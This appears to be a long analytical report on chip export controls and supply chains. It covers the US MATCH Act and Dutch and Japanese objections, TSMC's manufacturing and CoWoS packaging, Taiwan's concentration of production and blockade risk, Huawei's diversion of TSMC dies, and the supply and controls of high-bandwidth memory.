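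Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, confirm that the bill's text includes the MATCH Act but do not give the act's final deadline or servicing terms. They quote Chris McGuire, the former US official, who says the negotiated version is softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies may now sell to China. The House could vote within days, after which the Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it. Just before the text was released, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had called the act too broad and said it might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Including the act in the defence bill makes a delay less likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half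 a century.

### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that the United States has given up sales while its allies' companies filled the orders. Consistent with this argument, the House committee found that ASML and Tokyo Electron greatly increased their sales to Chinese companies that American firms could not freely supply. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors promise controls that apply uniformly to American and allied companies. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by Baumgartner's office, Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, says China is using American and allied tools to modernise its military.

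FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, makes the boldest claim. It says that tighter export rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing DUV machines obsolete within a few years. That is more plausible than a collapse within one year, but it assumes that Chinese factories cannot find enough help elsewhere. It also depends on the servicing ban, which the June version weakened more than any other part.

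Others share the aim but differ in emphasis. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue that Washington must rally its partners. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) warns that continued servicing by American and allied firms is speeding up China's development of its own immersion machines, and thinks existing US rules allow a response. If Chiu is right, part of the act's purpose is to force officials to use powers they already have.

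### ASML, The Hague, Tokyo and Beijing

China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+, down from 36% in 2024. A fifth of the company's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion would be €6.5 billion. The investment research firm Morningstar similarly estimates that the act threatens €5–7 billion in sales, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the figure higher, at up to $9 billion, or about a quarter of 2025 sales.

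ASML's losses would probably be smaller than these numbers. Morningstar thinks it could redirect most of the sales to other customers, which is credible during the present boom because every new advanced factory needs immersion machines as well as EUV ones. The same is not true of service income, because the machines already in China will stay there. A downturn would also make the lost customers much harder to replace.

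The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what ASML can sell. In November it formally rejected the proposal, citing sovereignty and the risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026), and called the proposal's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

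The April text comes close to supporting Sjoerdsma's warning, even though the warning sounds exaggerated. Chinese firms sell so few lithography machines that officials could easily conclude China makes no comparable machine of any kind, including the older dry DUV models. ASML would then keep only its existing foreign-owned customers in China. The June version gives officials more discretion by having them list tools that "warrant export controls" on security grounds.

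Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements. His claim that it is unnecessary is weak, because most of ASML's immersion machines went to China in 2024 under those agreements. The complaint about jurisdiction is stronger and has won support elsewhere in Europe. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Sjoerdsma left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill.

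If lobbying fails, the EU has two countermeasures. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with listed foreign laws, and its anti-coercion instrument, in force since late 2023, allows tariffs and other penalties against a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. Using either would require an EU-level decision, and the blocking statute has a poor record. In 2018 the EU extended it to cover renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more than the Iranian one.

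Japan has at least as much at stake. Tokyo Electron relied on China for a larger share of its 2024 sales than ASML did, and the act would also affect Nikon and Canon. Sponsors' complaints about unfair competition apply more to Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with American firms, than to ASML, which has no American rival.

The Chinese government condemned the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It can also retaliate against companies that comply. A 2021 law lets it act against companies that help carry out foreign sanctions on China, and it controls the export of rare-earth magnets used in ASML's machines.

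### Could American rules reach a Dutch machine?

On paper, American export controls could almost certainly cover foreign-made immersion machines. These machines contain many chips made with American tools or designed with American software, and the bill would set the threshold for American content at zero. The Commerce Department already claimed a zero threshold for some of these machines in 2023, so the act would widen an existing claim.

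The most practical way to enforce the restrictions is through Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego that makes lasers for immersion machines. The Commerce Department could let Cymer ship lasers to the Netherlands only for machines going to approved customers, and it could enforce this in the United States without help from Dutch officials. But a Japanese company, Gigaphoton, makes similar lasers, so ASML might eventually build immersion machines for China without Cymer's lasers. The Commerce Department would then have to rely on penalties. ChinaTalk lists fines, asset seizures and a cut-off from American technology.

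Such threats worked in 2020, when the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made for Huawei with American tools. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. ASML would have similar reasons to obey, because it has American factories and American customers such as Intel and Micron. The Dutch government could refuse to write the American ban into Dutch law, but it could not easily make ASML sell. Stopping all maintenance would be harder, because even if ASML withdrew its staff, former employees and independent engineers in China could keep servicing the machines with little to fear from American courts.

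The heaviest penalty, cutting off Cymer's parts, would hurt the United States too much to be a credible threat. ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone without those parts. At this year's capacity, a six-month stoppage would deprive TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers of about 32 machines, enough to make roughly two million advanced wafers a year at 20 EUV layers per wafer. American AI companies would suffer most because they buy so many of the resulting chips. Fines and narrow limits on Cymer's lasers are more credible threats.

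Partial enforcement of the act might be the worst result for American toolmakers, which still have large sales in China. If Washington stopped those sales but hesitated to punish allied companies, Tokyo Electron could take many of the orders. Under a clause in the June amendment meant to prevent this, officials need not impose unilateral controls where allied controls lack the same practical effect. A cautious administration might also use the clause as a reason to do nothing.

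Washington would also risk the cooperation it already has. The Dutch government withholds the licences for EUV machines and sees which Chinese companies apply for which immersion machines. CSIS forecasts that Dutch or Japanese help would let China replace American tools decades sooner, which suggests how much their goodwill matters. A European government is very unlikely to help China out of anger, but ASML and Tokyo Electron would have a new reason to buy fewer American parts, and each part they replaced would weaken future American threats.

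The dispute over the NXT:1980i ended when the Dutch government adopted its own licence requirement, which kept licensing decisions in Dutch hands. Something similar could happen again, though more is at stake because the earlier rule concerned a limited group of factories, while the MATCH Act could affect a fifth of ASML's revenue. The Dutch government might offer to cover all immersion machines but keep its discretion over servicing and older factories. American officials would then have to decide whether that had the "same practical effect" as their own controls.

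## Taiwan's advanced chip factories and packaging lines

Controls on machines rest on the idea that a country without the best tools cannot make the best chips. But a company that has those tools may still fall behind. Samsung began making 3 nm chips in June 2022, six months before TSMC. Intel already uses ASML's high-NA machines, which TSMC plans to adopt only in 2030, according to a transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call published by 张. Yet TSMC earned $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as Samsung's foundry business, as 蘇 reports in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026).

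### Why machines are not enough

A new machine comes with basic settings. The chipmaker's engineers have to work out the rest, and chipmakers keep the resulting recipes secret. An etching step depends on the gas mixture, pressure, temperature, power and time. If a process has 800 steps with five settings each, engineers must choose 4,000 values. Many of these settings interact. For example, a film laid down at a higher temperature may etch more slowly later. Intel found the interactions so hard to predict that it adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which each new factory duplicates the first in every detail that might affect the chips.

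Engineers improve a chipmaking recipe during production by tracing failed dies to the step that ruined them, changing a setting and waiting to see whether it helped. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, puts TSMC's 3 nm output at up to 175,000 wafers a month. At that rate, a fault that affects one wafer in 10,000 turns up 17 or 18 times a month. In a factory making 5,000 wafers a month, it turns up once every two months, and engineers may dismiss it as chance. A newcomer with poor yields sells little, so it makes few wafers and is slow to learn how to improve those yields.

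Even TSMC needs time to start a new factory using a manufacturing process it already knows. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) cites a Nikkei report that testing the lines and raising output can take up to a year after the tools arrive. Experienced staff hold much of the necessary knowledge. In 1996 TSMC set up WaferTech, a factory in Washington state, with three of its customers. Its managers expected higher costs than in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis, but TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later called the project a nightmare because of cost and staffing problems. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory, citing a shortage of skilled workers to install the equipment, and flew in technicians from Taiwan.

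A foundry also has to attract chip designers. Besides the design kit, designers need ready-made circuit blocks, such as memory interfaces, already tested on the foundry's process. TSMC has more than 500 customers, so the firms that sell these blocks have good reason to develop them for TSMC first.

Chip factories are so expensive that it is dangerous to build one without customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 chip and packaging plants in TSMC's $265 billion American programme, or about $22 billion each. Suppose equipment accounts for three quarters of the cost of a $20 billion factory and is written off over five years. The equipment then costs $3 billion a year whether or not it is running. That is about $8,300 per wafer at 30,000 wafers a month, but $16,700 at half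 that output, which is close to the $20,000 that Epoch AI estimates TSMC charges for a 3 nm wafer. TSMC can take the risk because its factories are full. Its capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

### TSMC, Samsung and Intel

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all now sell chips from what they call 2 nm-class processes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) dates Samsung's first product, a phone processor, and Intel's, a PC processor, to the first quarter of 2026, before any device with a 2 nm TSMC chip. TSMC had started volume production in late 2025, and 2 nm chips brought in 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The 3 nm and 5 nm generations, which today's leading AI accelerators use, brought in 61%.

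TSMC, Intel and Samsung do not publish comparable yields. TSMC says only that its 2 nm yield is good. Intel's finance chief said in October 2025 that yields on its newest process, 18A, were high enough to supply its products but too low for normal profit margins. South Korean press reports in late 2025 put Samsung's 2 nm yield at 50–60%, apparently for phone processors. If those dies measure about 100 square millimetres, the simple yield formula implies 0.5–0.7 defects per square centimetre. Fewer than 2% of 800-square-millimetre dies would then be free of defects. At that defect rate, Samsung would be a poor choice for a very large AI chip, even if many of the defective dies could be used with their damaged parts switched off.

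Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC for their main accelerators. Nvidia and Apple get most of TSMC's advanced capacity, and Amazon has recently secured more at 3 nm, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). Samsung's best-known AI customer is Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025. AMD still plans to make server processors on TSMC's 2 nm process in Arizona and to use the later A14 process there, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), although a DIGITIMES headline from around May 2026 described AMD as defecting to Samsung at 2 nm. Intel mainly uses its 18A process for its own processors, and AI chip designers have shown more interest in its packaging than in 18A.

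### How CoWoS packaging works

The original version of TSMC's CoWoS method has seven main steps:

1. A factory etches deep, narrow holes into a blank silicon wafer, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. It adds several layers of fine wiring on top. This wafer will become the interposers, and since it has no transistors, older lithography machines are good enough.
2. TSMC tests the finished logic wafers, cuts them up and keeps the working dies. The memory makers supply tested HBM stacks.
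3. A machine places the logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, so that thousands of tiny bumps of copper and solder line up. Heat melts the solder and joins them.
4. Resin fills the gaps between the bumps, and a moulding compound holds the dies in place.
5. A grinder thins the interposer wafer from about 0.8 mm to 0.1 mm, which exposes the copper in the holes. Another tool adds larger bumps to the exposed ends.
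6. A saw cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own logic and memory.
7. An assembly line solders each module to a substrate, a small board of resin and copper that spreads the connections out to fit the server's circuit board. It then adds a lid and tests the package.

The interposer's bumps can be about 40 micrometres apart, compared with roughly 150 on an ordinary substrate, so about 14 times as many connections fit in the same area. The eight HBM stacks in a B300 have 8,192 data connections in total, and each must be short to save power.

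Large modules tend to warp because silicon expands much less than resin when heated. Across a module 65 mm wide, a rise of 200 °C makes a difference of about 0.16 mm, as much as the spacing between the larger bumps. Large silicon interposers also crack easily, so for Nvidia's Blackwell chips TSMC uses a version of its CoWoS packaging called CoWoS-L, which replaces the single sheet of silicon with a resin layer that contains small silicon bridges where dense wiring is needed.

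Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports that at least 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packages work. A rival with a 90% packaging yield would ruin 100 sets of logic dies and HBM in every 1,000, while TSMC ruins 20 or fewer. For a designer who has already paid for scarce memory, the extra losses could easily outweigh the rival's lower packaging price.

### Packaging capacity and TSMC's rivals

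TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below are estimates from analysts and the trade press. They count interposer wafers.

| End of year | Wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026, earlier estimate | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026, September estimate | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

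AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), citing a Taiwanese report, adds that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 wafers a month by 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of a faster increase but notes that packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive. If the September estimate is right, capacity has grown about ninefold in three years, much faster than anyone could expand EUV production. Packaging is therefore an unusual chokepoint, because one company dominates it but investment can relieve a shortage fairly quickly.

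Bigger packages use up part of the growth. TSMC now mass-produces packages the size of five full lithography exposures, or about 4,300 square millimetres. At most 12 squares of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. TSMC is developing packages of 14 exposures, or squares about 110 mm wide. At most three of those fit on a wafer, although the wafer has the area of almost six. TSMC is therefore also working on CoPoS, a method that replaces round wafers with rectangular panels.

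Several companies can do at least part of this work. TSMC already outsources some of the substrate assembly and testing to other packaging firms, and Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC names Taiwan's ASE as a main beneficiary. Amkor, an American company with large plants in Asia, also offers interposer packaging, and Samsung has its own version. Intel's EMIB method puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate, so it needs no large interposer. When analysts asked about EMIB in July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said CoWoS capacity was still "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026). In China, JCET and Tongfu are developing similar skills for stacking memory.

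Wei says no other company mass-produces packages as large as TSMC's. That is a sales claim, but it is consistent with AI chip designers continuing to wait for CoWoS through years of shortage. Intel is their most plausible alternative because it has the technology and has factories outside Taiwan, though moving an accelerator to EMIB means redesigning the package.

### How much of this is in Taiwan

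Many published figures count companies by nationality instead of factories by location. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung 2026), a book by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, gives Taiwan over 78% of the foundry market at all nodes. For AI, the location of wafer production at 5 nm and below is a better measure. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC had 85–95% of world capacity at those nodes and made about 325,000 wafers a month in late 2025. If its first Arizona factory makes 20,000–30,000 of those wafers, Taiwan has 77–89% of the world total, with a central estimate of 83%.

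An often-quoted 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association put Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm at 92%. The Taipei Times (2023) reported an industry researcher's forecast that Taiwan's share at 7 nm and below would fall from 80% to 66% by 2026. The definitions differ, but production has probably moved away from Taiwan more slowly than that forecast implied.

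Packaging is even more concentrated in Taiwan. All the CoWoS lines behind TSMC's 90% market share are there, as are many of ASE's plants, so the island's share is probably above 90%. New plants will keep it high for some years. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* reports that TSMC will add three packaging plants at a site in southern Taiwan where two already operate.

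TSMC's overseas plants are at very different stages:

| Plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Tools going in; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2 nm and A16, the next generation | Production due by the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fifth | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December 2026 |
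| Arizona, packaging | Advanced packaging | Opening due by 2029 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first | 12–28 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 |

The fourth Arizona factory was at the site-preparation stage in July, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

The City of Phoenix reports that TSMC's first Arizona factory has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, which resolves one old doubt about American production. Costs are still higher, and TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in the following years. With a margin of 66%, it can easily afford that. The delay is more significant, since Arizona will get the 3 nm process almost five years after TSMC began production with it in Taiwan in late 2022.

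TSMC's Arizona factory can now make the logic dies for Nvidia's GB300 systems, but the company flies them to Taiwan for packaging, as Saleem reports in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026). There, they are packaged with HBM from South Korea. TSMC plans to open its own packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, according to Reuters' *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029* (2026). Amkor may start sooner, since it said in 2025 that its Arizona site would begin production in early 2028. In June, it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand advanced packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026).

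TSMC is expanding mainly in Taiwan, where it plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. SemiMedia cites an IDC forecast that foundry capacity at all nodes will grow by 8.4% a year in the United States and 2.8% in Taiwan until 2029. Over four years, that compounds to 38% and 12%, but the American industry starts from a far smaller base.

### What a blockade or war would cost

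The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity a year at risk. Of that, $1.6 trillion was the revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips for products such as phones, computers and cars. Rhodium assumed that Taiwan's trade with the rest of the world would stop, and it left out sanctions, military escalation and most knock-on effects.

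Bloomberg Economics included many of those effects in January 2024 and estimated much larger losses. In its blockade scenario, China cuts Taiwan off for a year, the United States and its allies restrict trade with China, and world output falls by 5% in the first year. In its war scenario, the United States joins the fighting, chip production in Taiwan stops, and the war severely disrupts trade and financial markets. World output falls by about 10%, or $10 trillion, with losses of 40% of output for Taiwan, 16.7% for China and 6.7% for the United States.

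These figures depend heavily on how far governments cut trade with China, which nobody can predict. They also predate most of the AI boom. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, now brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue. TSMC could package about 1.5 million accelerators a month, assuming 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month, 12 large packages per wafer and a 98% yield. A six-month stoppage would mean about nine million fewer accelerators. TSMC's Arizona factories could keep making dies meanwhile, but they would have few places to send them for packaging until the Arizona packaging plants open.

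Production would also restart slowly. A wafer typically spends around three months in the factory, and Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator ships about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished. Even if every plant survived undamaged, accelerators from new wafers would therefore take about five months to reach customers. A blockade could stop production quickly because Taiwan imports over 95% of its energy, and its stocks of liquefied natural gas, the main fuel for its power stations, have typically lasted about 11 days.

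### The dies that reached Huawei

A foundry is a good place to enforce export controls because a designer must hand over a chip's full layout before the foundry can make it. The foundry also knows the die size, transistor count and quantity ordered, though it may not know who will use the chips.

In October 2024, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a logic die made by TSMC. TSMC had sold matching dies to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments.

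Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way, almost twice its reported target of 1.6 million for 2026. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, SMIC would have needed about 138,000 wafers to make as many. That is seven months of the output that Nikkei's sources attributed to all of China. By lying, one customer thus gave Huawei more than a sizeable shipment of smuggled lithography machines could have.

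The US Commerce Department responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nm and below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and began requiring all foundries to presume that a logic die made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption if the designer is an approved company, or if the foundry or an approved packaging firm confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also report more about new customers.

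The transistor limit would probably have covered the Huawei dies. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on the same generation of 7 nm technology, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, an Ascend die of 665 square millimetres would have about 44 billion.

The limit does less to stop Huawei from ordering other types of chip under a false name. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that a Huawei server processor contained silicon from TSMC's 5 nm process, and that Huawei was probably getting network chips through shell companies. The evidence for the network chips is weaker. The rules cover all these products because Huawei is on the Entity List. To apply them, a foundry such as TSMC has to find out who owns its customer, which it can do much less reliably for a new company in China or Singapore than it can count transistors.

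### Does dependence on Taiwan deter an attack?

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is known as the silicon shield, a term the journalist Craig Addison popularised around 2000. According to this argument, an attack would destroy a supply that China also uses and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. China could not simply take over the factories, either. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Tung makes a diplomatic version of the argument, calling the world's chip supply inseparable from peace in the Taiwan Strait, though as a Taiwanese official he has an obvious interest in persuading other governments of this.

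Liu's point is convincing because a factory depends so much on recipes, parts and staff. But it only rules out capturing the factories as a motive, and China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China loses a sixth of its economic output, largely because trade and finance are disrupted. A government willing to accept that loss is unlikely to be deterred by the loss of Taiwan's chips.

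Export controls have also weakened Taiwan's "silicon shield." TSMC still makes phone chips for Chinese companies such as Xiaomi, but it can no longer make advanced AI chips for them. If its factories stopped, the United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips, while SMIC would keep producing chips for China. Both countries would be poorer, but China's relative position in AI might improve. Chinese leaders who cared mainly about the AI race could see the factories as a target.

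The same asymmetry makes limited coercion more tempting than invasion. China could inspect ships or delay fuel deliveries for a few weeks, frighten American technology companies and then stop. This would carry less risk of war than a landing, and China could adjust the pressure depending on how others responded. It would still be risky, because the United States could impose financial sanctions, and the Netherlands and Japan would have much less reason to resist a ban on servicing China's chipmaking machines.

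Dependence on Taiwan's chips therefore seems a modest deterrent to invasion and a more useful tool for coercion. Some Taiwanese critics fear that moving factories to Arizona will give the United States less reason to defend the island. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued by contrast that the United States could defend Taiwan better if it made half of its own chips. Neither effect can be large yet, because dies made in the United States still need to be packaged in Taiwan. That will start to change when Amkor and TSMC open their Arizona packaging plants, around 2028 and 2029.

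## High-bandwidth memory

TSMC's packaging lines cannot finish an accelerator without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Since December 2024, these companies have needed an American licence to sell it to China. Chinese chip designers now depend on the remains of an old stockpile, smuggled HBM, slower memory and early output from the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT.

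### Building a stack

HBM differs from the DRAM in a PC mainly in its number of connections. A PC memory module has 64 data connections, while a stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300, has 1,024. Each HBM3E connection carries about 8 gigabits a second, so one stack delivers roughly 1 terabyte a second.

Manufacturers build a stack in six main steps:

1. A memory factory makes DRAM dies on a wafer. It also gives each die thousands of copper-filled through-silicon vias, made much like the vertical connections in an interposer, to carry data and power up and down the stack.
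2. Testers find the working dies. The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds its back until the silicon is about 0.05 mm thick or less, which exposes the copper.
3. Plating tools add tiny solder bumps to the vias, and a saw or laser cuts the wafer into dies.
4. A bonding machine stacks 8, 12 or 16 memory dies on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the accelerator.
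5. Heat joins the bumps, and resin fills the gaps. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and then injects the resin. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and press each one down with heat.
6. Testers check the finished stack before it goes to the packaging plant.

In the newest generation, HBM4, each stack has 2,048 data connections and a more complex base die. SK Hynix has TSMC make these base dies, so some South Korean memory now depends on Taiwan too.

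American controls cover only part of this process. According to Epoch AI, Lam Research's tools for etching the vias are restricted but Tokyo Electron's are not, and few restrictions apply to grinding and bonding. Patel and colleagues add that CXMT can use older bonding machines, which are slower but raise the cost only slightly. The MATCH Act would close the gap for etching.

### Why taller stacks fail more often

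One bad die or bond usually ruins a whole stack, including the good dies in it. If each added die has a probability p of surviving the process, and failures are independent, then a stack of n dies has

yield = pⁿ

| Success rate per die | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Assuming that layers fail independently is optimistic for tall stacks. The finished stack can be no more than 0.7–0.8 mm high, so adding dies means making each one thinner, and thin silicon warps and cracks more easily. More layers also trap more heat.

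HBM makers lose dies in stacking as well as in fabrication. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35% of CXMT's dies for HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, pass their tests and that 70% of its eight-die stacks then work. The overall yield is 0.35 × 0.70, or about 25%, so CXMT has to make about 33 dies for each working stack. A stacking yield of 70% implies a success rate of 95.6% per die. At that rate, only 59% of 12-die stacks would work, and each working one would require about 59 dies. A 12-die stack would hold 50% more memory than an eight-die stack but use almost 80% more silicon.

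The leading suppliers have similar trouble with taller stacks. Wang and colleagues report cracked dies and heat problems in 12-die HBM4. They expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, to use stacks of 12 dies instead of 16, partly because 16-die stacks would waste too many scarce wafers.

### Three suppliers and a long shortage

SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Samsung's share was 21% a quarter earlier. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in volume in February, while SK Hynix had trouble getting its version through customers' tests.

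Samsung may since have taken the lead. The brokerage Bernstein used South Korean export statistics by region to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Its growth rates imply that the two companies were already nearly level in the second quarter, at $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, whereas Counterpoint had SK Hynix far ahead in that quarter. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would still leave SK Hynix first in the third quarter. The order is uncertain, but supply has become less dependent on one company than it was in 2025. The two South Korean firms together have over 80% of the market, so supply still depends heavily on one country.

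The three major memory makers are short of capacity. They had allocated all their DRAM and HBM output for 2027, and buyers typically got 60–70% of what they wanted, according to an August DIGITIMES report relayed by 鲍 in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份*. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Hsiao (2026) in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. Epoch AI reports that some customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

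Nobody knows how long the shortage will last. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* expects little relief from new plants before late 2027. Wang and colleagues forecast that the DRAM shortfall will grow from under 10% of demand in 2026 to the low or middle teens in 2027. SK Hynix warned in October that the shortage could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company benefits if this warning encourages customers to sign long contracts. Investors seem less convinced, since its share price was then about half its mid-year peak amid fears that AI spending would slow.

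The shortage of ordinary DRAM makes the HBM shortage harder to fix, because a memory maker that expands HBM now gives up very profitable sales of ordinary DRAM. HBM yields far fewer bits per wafer, and by early 2026 ordinary DRAM had become the more profitable product, according to Wang and colleagues. SK Hynix moved some of its capacity to ordinary server and mobile memory when its HBM4 ran late.

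Memory is also the largest cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated cost of each component by the number of chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had made. It found that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Logic dies stayed at 13–14%, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. One reason is that newer chips carry more memory, with Nvidia's B300 having about twice as much as the earlier H200.

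Epoch AI's error ranges for these shares are 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end if only the memory cost is uncertain. If every component's cost is wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap. The true share could have stayed flat only if the errors ran in opposite directions at the two dates, which is unlikely. Memory's share may well be higher by now. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) cites a TrendForce forecast that contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, would rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026.

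### The 2024 controls and the stockpile

The US Commerce Department announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. The rule covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of package area. HBM2E, the generation before HBM3, delivers about twice that. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to stacks made in South Korea.

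Chinese buyers had expected such controls for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks in total, 7 million of which it shipped in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI values the December shipments at about $1.4 billion, or $200 a stack. Samsung had plenty to sell because it was struggling to qualify its HBM for the leading American accelerators. With other suppliers included, China obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight each.

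Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei had used about 73% of its part of the stock by the end of 2025. If Huawei got 80% of the stacks and each held 16 gigabytes, it started with 166.4 million gigabytes. By then it had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. If a fifth of the memory was lost in packaging, those chips used 121.6 million gigabytes. The remaining 44.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026.

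Some HBM kept reaching China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which distributors sent China non-functional chips with HBM attached so that buyers could remove and reuse the memory. They think that route closed in 2025 after they exposed it. Wang and colleagues say Chinese firms still get HBM3 through offices and partner companies in third countries. Chinese buyers typically pay several times the price outside China for these supplies, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

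China's negotiating position suggests that the HBM controls are hurting it. In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the restrictions on HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, they did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

### CXMT's progress

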